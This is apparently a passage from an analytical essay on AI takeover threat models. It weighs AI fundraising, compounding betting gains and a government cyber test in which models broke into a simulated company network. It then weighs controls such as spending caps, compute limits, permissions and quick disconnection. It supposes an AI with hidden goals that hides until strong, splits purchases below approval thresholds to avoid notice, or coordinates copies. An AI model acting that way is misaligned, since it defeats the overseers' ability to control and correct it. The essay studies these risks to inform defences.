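The fourth experiment tested whether an AI could raise real money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and talked to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. They could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by just under 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and the earlier conversations with the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

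The AI was three times as effective, but its conversations cost more than they raised. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £2 and raised an extra 21 pence for the charity. The main expense was people's attention. An AI that could get attention without paying for it would do much better, but so might a human fundraiser.

Betting and investing don't depend on other people's attention in the same way. Under the Kelly rule, someone with a 55 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet needs about 460 bets to increase her money tenfold. An AI that could find 460 such bets every year would therefore turn $10,000 into $10 billion in six years. It would have to stake 10 per cent of its money each time, so its first bet would be $1,000. A bookmaker or a market might accept that without changing the price, so skill could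 be enough to start the growth. By the end, its bets would be close to $1 billion each, and the growth would stop because few markets could absorb bets that large at the same odds.

AI systems have shown little sign yet of even the modest edge, since every system in the football betting test lost money on average. AI has helped developers write far more software, but the apps they released did not attract more use. An AI working for itself would also need a bank account and a legal identity, or a person willing to provide them. An AI could still earn money quickly, but the growth model holds only if it keeps doing so however large it grows.

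### Breaking into computer networks

Official tests give more support to the threat argument for hacking, which could bring an AI computing power without anyone's consent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation, a small network with weak defences. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

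Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing to do so. Even experts who study these systems full time misjudged how soon a model would solve the test, which is some evidence that people may respond too slowly.

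The result does not show that an AI could do the same to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and gave them more access to internal systems than it intended, though no passwords. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a "major step change" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that it is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

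A security team could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose defenders had a 10 per cent chance of noticing and stopping an attack in each hour. A 15-hour attack would then succeed only about 21 per cent of the time, even if nothing else stopped it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, and an attack that quick would succeed about 57 per cent of the time. Faster reasoning therefore helps an attacker against human defenders even when the reasoning is no better. Haigh advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, not days, which would have been fast enough to interrupt many of these runs.

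Breaking into computer systems also gives an AI only limited resources and authority. It can run more copies of itself on the computers it takes over, but only until their owners disconnect them. Access to a bank's network does not by itself make other banks accept a payment, and access to a ministry's email does not make civil servants obey orders that look wrong. However, an attacker can sometimes impersonate people with authority, which is a reason to confirm important orders by some other means.

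### Limits on computing power, money and permissions

The table uses the growth model to compare ways of restraining an AI. It starts from the earlier example, in which an AI needs a millionfold increase, grows tenfold a year and faces a 30 per cent annual risk of discovery.

| Change | Chance of reaching its goal undiscovered |
|---|---|
| No change | 12% |
| A tenth of the starting money | 8% |
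| Half the growth rate | 1.4% |
| Twice the rate of discovery | 1.4% |

Someone who accepts the threat argument should therefore care less about the AI's starting budget than about anything that lets its resources compound. A continuing limit on spending restricts an AI more than a small starting budget does. If it can spend only $1,000 a day, it will have spent at most about $2.2 million after six years, however well it invests. A limit on computing power works similarly, because it restricts how many copies of the AI can run and makes it harder to train a better model. Both limits work only while the AI cannot get round them, so people who expect it to be very good at hacking will also want secure data centres.

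Patel thinks permissions matter most because they are how people give an AI authority. The important decisions are whether an AI may sign contracts, hire people, move money or change other computer systems, and who answers for what it does. Limits on a single AI would miss part of the risk. If a thousand firms each gave copies of the same model control of a $10 million budget, the copies would together control $10 billion without any of those budgets growing. That would be dangerous if the copies shared a goal their owners did not know about. A regulator who shared Patel's view but feared this outcome would have to track the total control firms had given each model.

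titotal's argument favours keeping humanity's advantage overwhelming and ready to use. People would need to keep control of electricity and servers, be able to disconnect an AI quickly, and have weaker but more trustworthy AI systems to help them. Haigh's advice to organisations includes similar precautions, such as removing internet access from systems that don't need it and preparing to isolate compromised ones. Such measures cost little if the fear turns out to be mistaken, because they also protect against human attackers.

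If a capable AI would hide until it was strong, good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe to relax these limits. The limits would therefore have to apply to every sufficiently capable system, including those that had never caused trouble, which would make them expensive. A firm that requires a manager to approve each of its AI's purchases loses much of the speed it paid for. If it requires approval only for purchases above $10,000, an AI that wanted to avoid attention could make many smaller ones, so the firm would also need to limit total spending.
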